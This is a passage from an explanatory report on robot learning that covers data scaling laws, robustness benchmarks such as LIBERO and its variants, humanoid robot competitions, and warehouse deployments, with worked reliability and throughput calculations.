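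*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest tests of this kind, with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on a real arm. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that carried a camera, so they could work in many places without moving a robot. The team then put the arm on a movable table with its own power supply and tested it in rooms outside the training data. In each room, they ran the policies they were comparing in random order from the same starting positions, and the person scoring the trials did not know which policy was running.

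Most of the experiments used two tasks. In one, the robot picked up a capped bottle, tipped it over a mug and set it on a coaster. In the other, it placed a computer mouse on a pad. Each step earned up to three points, which the team converted to a score between 0 and 1.

Policies adapted to new objects more easily than to new rooms. After training with 8 objects in a single room, they scored above 0.8 on unfamiliar objects in that room, and with 32 objects they scored above 0.9. Scores in unfamiliar rooms rose more slowly as the number of training rooms grew. The team then varied both together, using 32 places with a different object in each, and added two more tasks. All the results below come from tests in eight new rooms with new objects.

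| Task | Average score | Success rate | Standard deviation between rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 0.92 | 85% | 19 points |
| Placing a mouse | 0.93 | 92.5% | 10 points |
| Folding a towel | 0.95 | 87.5% | 17 points |
| Unplugging a charger | 0.89 | 90% | 14 points |

Trials in the same room tend to have similar results, as trials with the same person did in the handover studies, so the precision of the estimated success rate depends more on the number of rooms than on the number of trials. For pouring, the 95% confidence interval for the average success rate in new rooms is about 69% to 100%.

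Recording more demonstrations in the same rooms soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair of room and object, which came to about 400 with 8 pairs and 1,600 with 32. Once the training data covered 16 rooms, putting extra objects in each room also made little difference. A company may therefore gain more from recording for an afternoon in each of many buildings than from recording for a year in one laboratory.

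### From 90% to 99%

Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law in the number of training environments. If $F$ is the failure rate and $N$ the number of environments, a power law has the form

$$F(N) = F_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where $F_0$ is the failure rate after $N_0$ environments and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls. Suppose failures fall with the square root of the number of environments ($\alpha = 0.5$) and stand at 40% after 10. A failure rate of 4% is a tenth of that, which takes 100 times as many environments, or 1,000. Reaching 1% takes 16,000.

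These totals depend heavily on the exponent. With $\alpha = 1$, the same robot would need 100 environments to reach 4% and 400 to reach 1%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it would need about 22,000 and 2.2 million.

For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predict from their fitted line that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of room and object. The policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933. Cutting the shortfall from 0.067 to 0.01 with 37 times as many pairs implies an exponent of about 0.53, close to the 0.5 (a square root) in the example. This is approximate because the fitted line may not pass exactly through the measured score. The implied shortfall after 10 pairs is about 12%, compared with 40% in the example.

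Four people collected the data for the towel and charger tasks in one afternoon. At that pace, collecting 1,191 pairs for one task would take them about 19 afternoons, plus the time to find and reach 1,191 different places. A company could manage that. By the same law, a score of 0.999 would require about 95,000 pairs, or some 1,500 afternoons.

The prediction extends far beyond the data. The team fitted each line to six points, the largest at 32 environments, and considered six points too few to estimate whether some errors would remain however many rooms they added. If a gripper too weak for some bottles put 2% of the possible score out of reach, for example, the policy would never reach 0.99, even with more rooms. The score also gives partial credit, so a shortfall of 0.01 does not equal a 1% failure rate. In pouring, a shortfall of 0.08 went with a failure rate of 15%.

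### Unfamiliar homes and other laboratories

The start-up Physical Intelligence attempted longer tasks with π0.5, a vision-language-action model trained on data from several kinds of robot and from the web. *π0.5* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes tests only in places absent from the training data. The team made its measured comparisons in mock homes, because it could arrange them the same way for every policy, and ran the most realistic test in three real homes. A wheeled robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms there, in sequences lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

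This goes well beyond putting a mouse on a pad, although Physical Intelligence calls the model "far from perfect". Three homes are also a small sample. Even if a robot worked well in all three, it might work in as few as 37% of similar homes (the lower bound at 95% confidence).

No single laboratory can easily visit hundreds of homes, so researchers have begun to share the work. In a project called RoboArena, evaluators at several institutions use the same type of arm but choose their own scenes and tasks. They run two policies without knowing which is which and record the one that did better. A standard way to combine such comparisons gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

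$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A policy whose strength is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of their comparisons. Evaluators can compare policies on tasks that nobody standardized in advance, so the tests cover more variety than a fixed list would. But the strengths are only relative. A policy can rank first by doing a little better than others that nearly always fail, so a buyer would still need success rates.

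Testing on many machines also introduces unintended variation. Hickok cites a study of low-cost arms at different sites in which the motors' zero positions differed between arms. At a facility that ran 2,518 trials on many such arms, a camera went out of alignment and the test objects wore down. These problems make it harder to compare policies fairly, but a robot in someone's home will have them too.

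### High scores that collapse

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, such as putting a tin of soup into a basket. Leading policies succeed in over 95% of trials. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. A high score therefore mostly measures whether a policy can repeat the tasks it was trained on.

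*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on these tasks, changing one aspect at a time. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a newer model, ABot-M0, with the same changes and no extra training. The table gives success rates for ABot-M0 and three of the earlier models.

| Policy | Unchanged | New background | New lighting | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
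| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 92% | 86% | 60% | 37% |
| π0 | 94% | 79% | 80% | 16% | 7% |
| UniVLA | 95% | 80% | 59% | 4% | 50% |
| ABot-M0 | 97% | 94% | 95% | 66% | 61% |

The widely quoted drop from 95% to below 30% occurred only with some models and some changes. Most policies performed fairly well with a new background but badly with a new viewpoint. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. Without one, a version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 17% of trials when the main camera moved. ABot-M0 succeeded in 80% across all 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, so newer models have recovered part of the loss.

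When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in one group of tasks, the models OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. Some of their other results need correcting. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the released test software gave the policy the original instruction even in trials that scored it on a new one, so a policy could fail by correctly following the instruction it received.

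Chen and colleagues fixed the error and tested two newer policies, running 500 trials for each combination of change and task group. The ranges below cover LIBERO's four task groups.

| Change | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92–99% | 89–96% |
| Instruction reworded | 91–99% | 88–98% |
| Object looks different | 67–98% | 55–93% |
| Objects swap places | 9–47% | 0–2% |
| Different task requested | 11–53% | 9–51% |

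Performance therefore still collapses after the correction, though mainly where the robot has to move differently. The altered tasks could be done. In the group where π0.5 scored 11% when given a different task, a simple program that knew the objects' exact positions succeeded in 90 of 100 trials.

To find out what the robot did when it failed, the team watched 381 trials in which π0.5 faced a changed scene or instruction. In 69% of them, it carried out a movement familiar from training, and in only 4% did it move without any recognizable plan. The policy used the camera to steer its hand but not to choose its target. In nine trials, the team swapped two objects and also shifted them, and each time the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for the wrong object, which stood where the right one had been.

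The simulator's physics was the same in training and testing, so none of these losses comes from a reality gap, and perfect contact equations would not have prevented them.

### Several changes at once, and changes to the robot

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on 42 types of change, some of which happen while the robot is working, such as an object moving away. Success rates were 64% to 99% on the unchanged tasks. They fell to averages of 34% to 71% when the change came before the start and 35% to 82% when it came partway through. Pausing after the disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of five policies, which suggests that a robot could avoid some failures by waiting.

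Combining changes lowered success rates much more. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of trials with one change and 87% to 99% with another, but only 9% to 13% with both. If the two changes had caused failures independently, success with both would have been between 63% and 87%. This result may exaggerate the policies' weakness. All five scored close to 12.5%, the score of a policy that always solves one of the eight test tasks and never the other seven. Such similar scores from such different policies could mean that the combination made most of the tasks nearly impossible.

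Real sites also differ in how people install the robot. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the hardware and its set-up, including the camera mounting, the table height, the gripper pads and how strongly the motors responded to commands. The average success rate of nine models fell from 93% to 77% at the third of five severity levels and to 51% at the fifth. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven models kept on average 48% of their normal success rate when their commands took effect late, and 39% when the reported position of the hand contained errors.

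Simulators often leave out these effects, which caused failures here in ordinary picking and placing. Whether they would cause failures on a real robot depends on how large they are on that robot. A well-maintained arm may never reach the highest severity.

### What pretrained models already know

Large pretrained models might make much of this room-by-room training unnecessary. A model trained on millions of pictures can already recognize mugs in different kitchens, and a language model can interpret "cup" as meaning a mug. A robot would then need its own data only for movement.

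There is good evidence for part of this. Lin and colleagues' pouring policy scored 0.03 in new rooms when they trained its image-processing part from scratch, and 0.90 when they started from a network pretrained on ordinary images and adjusted it to the robot's data. The LIBERO results also fit, since reworded instructions hardly affected the newer policies and new lighting hardly affected ABot-M0. General-purpose language models also add some spatial reasoning. In Hickok's simulated tests, a language model that wrote control programs and left the grasping to a robot policy solved 75% of the problems that required turning an object to fit a tight space, while no robot policy solved more than 17% on its own.

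Pretraining helped much less when the camera moved, the arm started in a different pose or the commands arrived late. Pictures from the web do not show how a particular arm responds to a command or where its hand is relative to its camera. Lin and colleagues' policy scored zero when they kept the pretrained network fixed, so even the visual part needed training on data from the task.

π0.5 can clean an unfamiliar kitchen but fails when two objects swap places in LIBERO. Part of the explanation is probably that the LIBERO version had received further training on demonstrations in which each instruction nearly always went with the same movement. The policy could do well by linking the instruction directly to the movement and ignoring the layout. Using more of these demonstrations did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of the original data from 25% to 100%, success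 with swapped objects or a new task stayed at least 34 percentage points below normal.

A later test on a real arm compared two kinds of training data, with 400 demonstrations for each policy. The ordinary method succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. A policy trained on matched examples, in which the same instruction called for different movements in different layouts, succeeded in 35 of 40. At least some of the missing ability to generalize is therefore easy to add once researchers know what the data lacks.

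The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence sees early signs that its newer model, π0.7, can recombine learned skills. If the company is right, a robot could handle some new tasks without new demonstrations, although a new skill made from old movements would still depend on how the hardware responds.

### Scenes made by software

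Software can also generate many different training rooms from a designer's rules for where furniture, objects and lamps may go (procedural generation). Nobody has to travel, and the number of rooms grows with computing power. If the power law held for generated rooms, producing 16,000 of them would not be very difficult.

Generated variety does help. Chen and colleagues made mirrored and shifted copies of LIBERO's training scenes, replayed suitably altered movements in them and kept the successful ones. Together with the matched training, this raised π0.5's success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. But on one group of tasks, their first attempt reduced success on the unchanged tasks from 94% to 24%. Mirroring the scenes from front to back had changed the movement the robot needed while leaving the main objects in similar parts of the image, so the policy learned from scenes that looked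 alike but required different actions. Adding a sideways shift made the scenes distinguishable and restored most of the performance.

As with domain randomization, the benefit of varied training depends on which variations the designers include. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, further training on altered tasks raised π0.5's average success on other altered tasks from 48% to 70%. More than two thirds of that gain came from tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path, where success rose from 20% to 96%. With a misaligned camera, success rose only from 8% to 21%. Cui and colleagues found that training on visual changes did not protect policies against faults that left the camera image unchanged, such as a weaker motor response.

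A generator with 50 layouts, 20 floor patterns, 10 kinds of lighting and 30 sets of objects can produce 300,000 different scenes, but if the floor has the same friction everywhere in all of them, the policy has trained on only one level of floor friction. Hickok's simulator contains 138 household objects in a wide range of shapes, but all of them are rigid, so rearranging them does not prepare a robot to grip a bag of crisps that crumples.

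Designers can add friction or soft bags to the simulation once they know that these matter. Tests in real buildings help them find such omissions, since a robot's failure on a wet floor, for example, shows what the simulation lacks. But they still have to test in a place where the problem occurs to discover it.

### Rare obstacles and long shifts

Some problems occur in only a few places. Suppose 1 home in 50 has something that makes the robot fail, such as a glass table that its camera cannot see. A test in eight randomly chosen homes has an 85% chance of including no such home. Researchers would need to test in 149 homes for a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same calculation that gave 299 flawless trials for 99% reliability. Running more trials in the same eight homes would not help if none of them had the problem. A program that generates simulated homes would include glass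 tables only if somebody had thought to add them.

Short visits also miss problems that take time to develop. The four-legged robot with the 5 kg load overheated after 19 minutes, so 15-minute tests would have missed the problem no matter how many buildings they covered. Tests in one season leave out most of the year's weather, and a policy that works in a home at one time of year may fail there in March, when the low sun shines into the camera.

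Long jobs are also harder than the subtasks that make them up. Understanding AI reports that robot models are not yet reliable enough to complete sequences of tens or hundreds of different subtasks. If a robot succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a sequence of 20 subtasks 12% of the time. To complete the sequence 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each subtask about 99.5% of the time. A robot that notices a dropped plate and picks it up again can complete the sequence as often with a lower success rate on each subtask, but a test that ends at the first mistake does not measure that ability.

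## Records of robots in competitions and at work

Races, contests and paid jobs test robots in front of people who did not build them, and often last longer than laboratory trials. The fastest humanoid robots more than doubled their running speed between 2025 and 2026. Robots learned household tasks sooner than at least one expert had expected, but they still do them slowly and often fail.

### Race times

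The Beijing half-marathon of 19 April 2026 followed a road course with more than ten types of terrain, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Honor's liquid-cooled robot, Lightning, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. AP's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reports that the human record is about 57 minutes and that the winning robot of 2025 took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

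That August, Beijing also hosted the second World Humanoid Robot Games. A robot model called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the first day, 8.86 seconds on the fourth and 8.64 seconds in the final, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) gives the times for 400 metres.

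| Race | 2025 | 2026 | Average speed in 2026 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon (winner) | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 3.2 times |
| 400 metres (large robots) | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 2.3 times |
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times |

The 2025 sprint time comes from Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) and is consistent with the "more than 20 seconds" in *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) instead puts the 2025 best at just over 12 seconds, possibly because it counts a different class of race. Even by that figure, the robots would have become about 40% faster in a year.

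Better simulation training can explain only part of this. Guo Yijie, who leads Tiangong Ultra's development, said the team had upgraded the hardware as well as the control software and the training data (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). Honor gave its runner legs about 95 cm long. The Games also grew from about 500 robots to 2,056, and the fastest of 2,000 robots will usually be faster than the fastest of 500, even if the average robot has not improved.

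The record runs ended badly for the machines. Several sprinters hit a padded barrier behind the finish line, sparks flew, and staff used fire extinguishers. Stretcher crews carried almost all the runners away. Poor braking was one cause, but the robots also had little room. On a surface with friction coefficient $\mu$, the shortest stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At the winner's average speed of 11.6 metres per second and a coefficient of 0.8, this comes to 8.5 metres, and the barrier stood only several metres past the line. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, recover from mistakes and carry on working. A race time counts a robot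 that breaks after nine seconds as a success.

### Holson's household tasks

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household tasks for robots in five categories, with bronze, silver and gold levels. The tasks included turning a sock inside out, unlocking a door with a key and peeling an orange. Holson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that each task would require new capabilities in robotic manipulation, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more to achieve.

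The first results came on 22 December. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes further training the company's latest robot model separately for each task. People first performed each task by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), which produced less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The sock task took 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours.

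The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps or stages. A comparison model trained on images and text but not on earlier robot data never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. The nine hours were therefore enough only because the robots' model had already trained on a large collection of robot recordings.

Understanding AI reports that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, a robot that succeeds 52% of the time takes about 8 to 19 times as long as a person to complete a task, plus the time to put things back. Physical Intelligence did not try to reach the highest possible success rate, so 52% is not a limit of the method.

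Understanding AI counts ten completed tasks, while Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts eleven. The difference is probably the orange-peeling task. The robot could not peel the orange with its gripper and used a metal tool, which broke the rules, so Physical Intelligence does not count the task. The gripper was also too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, a problem that further training cannot solve.

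Holson had expected spreading peanut butter and inserting a key to require force sensors, but the robot had none. Holson thinks the cameras near its fingers let it judge forces from how the rubber fingertips, the knife and the bread bend. This weakens the case that robots need a separate sense of touch for such work. It is still consistent with the experiment in which a robot hand could hardly turn a cube without touch sensors, because that policy received no camera images showing how the fingers and cube deformed.

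The result may not carry over to other homes. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. In January 2026, he published a harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of these tasks, although companies may not have tried them or may have tried without publishing the results.

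### Why running transfers more easily

To simulate a running robot, engineers need an accurate model of one machine, whose parts they can weigh and whose motors they can test. The ground only pushes back on the feet. "The floor doesn't do anything," Brian Machado, head of the start-up Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. Training with varied friction and bumps covers most surfaces the robot will run on.

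A robot that handles objects also has to deal with the weight, friction, shape and stiffness of each one. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a simulator that represents a T-shirt as a grid of 20 by 20 points has to track 1,200 coordinates. A small error in simulating how the fabric sticks to itself can change which fold forms. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung writes that a sleeve may be hidden under another garment, so the robot cannot see the object's full shape before it starts.

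Running also gives the robot frequent chances to correct itself. Let $e_k$ be the error in its movement after step $k$, $\rho$ the fraction of that error that remains after the next correction, and $w$ the new error that each step adds. Then

$$e_{k+1} = \rho\, e_k + w$$

If the robot corrects half the error at every step ($\rho = 0.5$) and each step adds 1 cm, the error never exceeds 2 cm, however long the race. A robot hand that pushes a box across a table without camera feedback corrects nothing ($\rho = 1$), so at 1 cm per push its error could reach a metre after 100 pushes. With a camera, the robot can reduce the error after each push, but only while the box is still on the table. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers recovering from errors the hardest part of household work, because the robot has to recognise that something has gone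 wrong and then decide what to do.

Running also has a simpler reward than folding a shirt. A program can score a running robot by its speed and whether it stays upright. To score a folded shirt, the program needs a measure of neatness that a policy cannot satisfy by squashing the shirt into a tight bundle.

Handling skills are also harder to transfer to a different robot. Fung points out that a fixed arm can reach across a table without having to keep its balance, while a humanoid may have to move its hips and feet. The Open X-Embodiment research project has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot so that robots can learn from one another's data. Such data can teach a policy where a shirt's shoulders are likely to be, but the policy still has to learn how to grasp them with its own robot's hands.

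The race times and Physical Intelligence's 52% do not directly test this explanation. Physical Intelligence taught the household skills with real demonstrations, so its failures show that handling is difficult even without a simulator. The 52% is also an average over all attempts, whereas a record is the best run by the best robot, so a robot that fell in half of its races could still hold one.

### Contests that do not fit the pattern

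Some contests were much harder for legged robots than flat running. The winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes and 11 seconds, 6.6 times as long as the record for a flat 400 metres. Obstacles slow people down too, but a robot also has to perceive each one and adapt its whole body to it, which Guo called the biggest challenge of the race. The team trained its robots on recordings of human movement and taught them to get up after a fall.

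In the tug-of-war, robots could not predict how their opponent would pull. The lightweight winner, a 39 kg robot from Yobotics, competed without human intervention, according to Global Times' *Precision and power* (2026). The company had simulated several postures and chosen a sideways stance. The opponent acted on the robot mainly through a single changing force along the rope, which is much simpler to simulate than a pile of clothes. But training could not remove the limit set by friction, and the rules banned spikes. If the rope is level and the floor's coefficient of friction is 0.8, a 39 kg robot's feet start to slide at a pull of about 306 newtons.

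In pitch-pot, a traditional Chinese game, players throw an arrow into a pot, and a small change in grip sends the arrow in another direction. The winning team, from the robot maker AgiBot, had its robot take the arrow from the rack with one hand and throw it with the other, which kept the grip point fixed. This removed a source of variation before the throw, much as a factory fixture holds each part in the right place.

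Table tennis robots also learned to strike an object in simulation, but every ball has nearly the same size and weight, and each contact is brief. Movements learned in simulation seem to transfer well when they depend on few unknown properties of the surroundings and the robot can correct its errors in time. This applies to hands as well as legs, but household work rarely meets either condition.

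### Remote control

About 40% of the robots in the half-marathon navigated autonomously, and people controlled the others remotely. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the title went to an autonomous robot that finished in 50:26, because the scoring rules favoured autonomy. If the two machines were otherwise alike, navigating autonomously added about two minutes.

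No person could balance a running robot by controlling each joint, so the operator presumably chose the robot's direction and speed while software moved the legs. A remote-controlled race therefore still tests the walking policy. But someone who teleoperates a robot's hands usually guides each movement, so a teleoperated chore mostly tests the hardware and the operator's skill.

Gizmodo (2026) reports that the Games required autonomy in basic running races, football, table tennis and dancing, but allowed remote control in weightlifting, kickboxing and jumping. In the practical contests, remote-controlled robots generally received half credit. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes one of these contests, held in an apartment, where 38 teams' robots had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang laundry. Each robot also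 had to interrupt its chores to take in a parcel, then resume them.

If a person intervened even once in the apartment, judges counted the entire run as remote-controlled. A team that expected to earn 200 of the 300 points with an operator would receive 100, so it would score higher by running autonomously only if it expected to earn more than 100 that way. A score of 100 could therefore come from a robot that did a third of the work alone or one that did two thirds with help.

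Teleoperation can also show whether a robot's body or its policy limits what it can do. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, apparently under remote control. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not.

### Robots in warehouses and a laundromat

Records of robots doing paid work are longer, but most of the figures come from companies that sell the robots. A reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off shelves in a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute for delivery workers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* describe Digit, a humanoid that lifts plastic containers, or totes, from mobile robots onto conveyors for the logistics company GXO. Physical Intelligence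 (2026) published accounts by Ultra and Weave, two firms that use its models. Ultra's robots pack online orders, and Weave's fold laundry.

| Robot and place | Result | Who observed or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Galbot, warehouse in China, May 2026 | About 40 seconds per item | Visiting reporter |
| Galbot, newer sites | Twice as fast | Galbot |
| Digit, GXO site in Georgia, US | More than 100,000 totes | GXO |
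| Digit, GXO site in Georgia, US | About 98% accuracy | Agility, Digit's maker |
| Ultra, customer's warehouse, by February 2026 | 96.4% autonomy over a full shift | Ultra |
| Weave, San Francisco laundromat, by February 2026 | 50% fewer interventions after pretraining included Weave's own data | Weave |

At forty seconds per item, a robot picks 90 items an hour, and the newer robots would pick about 180. These rates exclude the time Galbot spent retraining the robot for each new product. A pharmacy that rarely changes its stock could spread the retraining over thousands of picks, but a shop that gets new products every week could not.

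If the 96.4% refers to working time, a person controlled Ultra's robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after several robots. If each robot needs help 3.6% of the time, independently of the others, at least two robots need help at once about 5% of the time in a group of ten and 16% of the time in a group of 20. Because people step in, customers may receive correctly packed orders even when the policy has failed, so customer complaints would understate the robot's errors.

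GXO began testing Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit in late 2023 and signed a commercial agreement in June 2024. At an assumed 120 totes an hour, moving 100,000 totes would take 833 hours. Agility's press release *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* gives the total operating time of earlier robots as more than 65,000 hours. Dividing the tote total by these hours would not give a valid throughput, because the hours include work for other customers and possibly much slower work.

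*The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an outside analysis by Nexithon Technologies, reports a smaller scale of use for Digit, based on the filing Agility made when it went public in November. Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. It had commitments for nine facilities, but customers had confirmed only one deployment, and its flagship customer had three robots. The low revenue suggests that few robots were doing paid work. It does not show that the robots work badly, since a young company may charge little for trials.

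The industry's sales figures also don't measure how many robots do useful work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working. He said customers bought most of the others for entertainment.

Home robots are at an earlier stage. People's Daily wrote in August 2026 that housekeeping and care robots were "still in the pilot and validation phase", as quoted by ABC News. Weave builds robots for homes, but it tested its robot's folding in a laundromat, where the robot handles far more clothes per day and the surroundings change less.

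### Charging and repairs

Digit 4, the model at GXO, runs for two hours per hour of charging, so it can work at most 16 hours a day. Three of these robots could together log about 17,500 hours a year, or fewer than 53,000 since the GXO trial began, so some of the 65,000 hours must come from other robots. Agility says that Digit 5 will run for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging, which would allow almost 22 hours of work a day.

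Charging that quickly heats the battery. To restore the charge in a tenth of the time the robot took to use it, the charger must supply ten times the average current that the robot draws. The rate of heating grows with the square of the current, so the battery would produce heat a hundred times as fast as it did while the robot worked, and ten times as much in total. Better cooling or lower resistance can make this manageable. It will take months of use to find out how quickly the battery ages.

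Breakdowns reduce working time further. If a robot runs for an average time $T_f$ between failures and each repair takes $T_r$, the share of time in which it is fit to work is

$$A = \frac{T_f}{T_f + T_r}$$

A robot that runs for 50 hours between failures and needs five hours of repair is available 91% of the time. With Digit 4's charging ratio, it would work for about 61% of the day. Punto Informatico reports that Agility's fleet software tracks availability, throughput and the average time between incidents. Those numbers would be far more useful to a buyer than a fleet's total hours.

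### Errors over many steps

A robot that completes each step with probability $p$ and cannot correct its errors completes all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, as in the earlier example of 20 subtasks.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a robot's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% means removing nine out of ten errors. A robot that still makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them does equally well, completing 100 steps about 90% of the time. Memory may also be a limit, since Physical Intelligence's most recent model can keep track of at most 15 minutes of earlier work, according to Understanding AI.

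The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors are unrelated, but real errors often cluster. Suppose a robot makes no errors in half of all homes and fails at 2% of steps in the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%. In the difficult homes, it completes only 13%.

Viewers also cannot tell from a single video how reliable a robot is unless they know how many attempts were made. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes the robot maker Figure as claiming a four-minute autonomous task with 61 actions. A robot with 99% success per action would complete the task 54% of the time. At 95%, it would succeed in only about 4% of attempts, but a team that filmed 23 attempts could expect one perfect video.

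Digit's work largely avoids this problem because each tote is a separate job. At 98% accuracy, it mishandles about two of every 100 totes, and those mistakes do not affect the rest. If the 100 totes were steps in a single assembly, it would finish the assembly only 13% of the time. Companies have good reason to begin with short, repetitive jobs like this, but success rates on them are weak evidence of how well a robot would cook a meal or assemble a cabinet.

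The choice of jobs can also distort trends in success rates. Agility plans for Digit 5 to unload pallets, feed machines and help with packing as well as move totes. If it handled totes with 98% success and spent half its time on a new job with 80% success, its average would drop to 89%, even though the robot could do more than before. A company could also raise its average by dropping a difficult customer. Ultra compared successive models on order packing and reported higher success rates and shorter cycle times with the newer model. This comparison is more informative because the type of work stayed the same.

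## Scaling studies and forecasts of the pace of physical capability

Cheaper computing speeds up some parts of robotics much more than others. Training a simulated robot to walk now takes minutes, or less than one minute on the fastest systems, but 299 trials of a single handling task still take about eight hours on one physical arm. The overall gain depends on how developers divide their time between simulation and physical trials.

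### A formula for the bottleneck

Suppose developers spend a fraction $h$ of a project on work with real hardware and the rest on programming, simulation and training networks. If everything except the hardware work becomes $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

The work that can't be sped up limits how much faster a whole project can become. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. If 30 days of a 100-day project require real hardware and the other 70 days of work become 10 times faster, the project finishes in 37 days (30 + 7), about 2.7 times as fast. Even unlimited computing would leave the 30 days of hardware work, so the project could never be more than about 3.3 times as fast.

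The 30% is an illustration, and the real share is probably lower for a running robot than for one that inserts plugs. The formula also treats the hardware work as fixed, although larger fleets and better simulators can shorten it.

If three robots split the hardware work evenly, the project takes 10 + 7 = 17 days and is 5.9 times as fast. Ten arms could finish the 299 trials in under an hour. But robots can only share work that does not have to happen in order. A team that redesigns a gripper after each test has to wait for the test to finish and the new part to arrive. If such steps take 15 of the 30 days, the project still takes 15 + 7 = 22 days with unlimited robots, which is 4.5 times as fast as before. More robots also need more operators and repairs.

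A better simulator moves work from hardware, which is slow, to simulation, which is fast. If simulation replaced two thirds of the hardware work, the project would need 10 + 9 = 19 days. Measured savings are smaller so far. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method called SureSim, which runs a few trials both in simulation and on a real robot to estimate the simulator's error. It then uses that estimate to correct many further simulated trials. SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials to estimate a robot's success rate with the same precision. If all 30 days of hardware work went on such trials, a 25% saving would raise the overall gain from 2.7 to 3.4 times. The correction holds only for the policies and conditions in which researchers measured it, so they have to check it again when either changes.

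Faster software can also increase the amount of hardware testing. A team that trains ten policies in the time it once needed for one has nine more to test on robots, unless its simulator can reliably eliminate the bad ones. *Physical AI* calls the supply of robot time, operators and resets "physical interaction capacity" and argues that it has to grow along with investment in computing.

### What robot scaling laws measure

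Developers of language models use scaling laws to predict how much a model will improve with more data or computing. A common form is

$$L = L_{\text{floor}} + a N^{-\alpha} + b D^{-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error on examples outside its training data, $N$ is its number of adjustable parameters and $D$ is the amount of training data. $L_{\text{floor}}$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. If $\beta$ is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the part of the error that comes from limited data.

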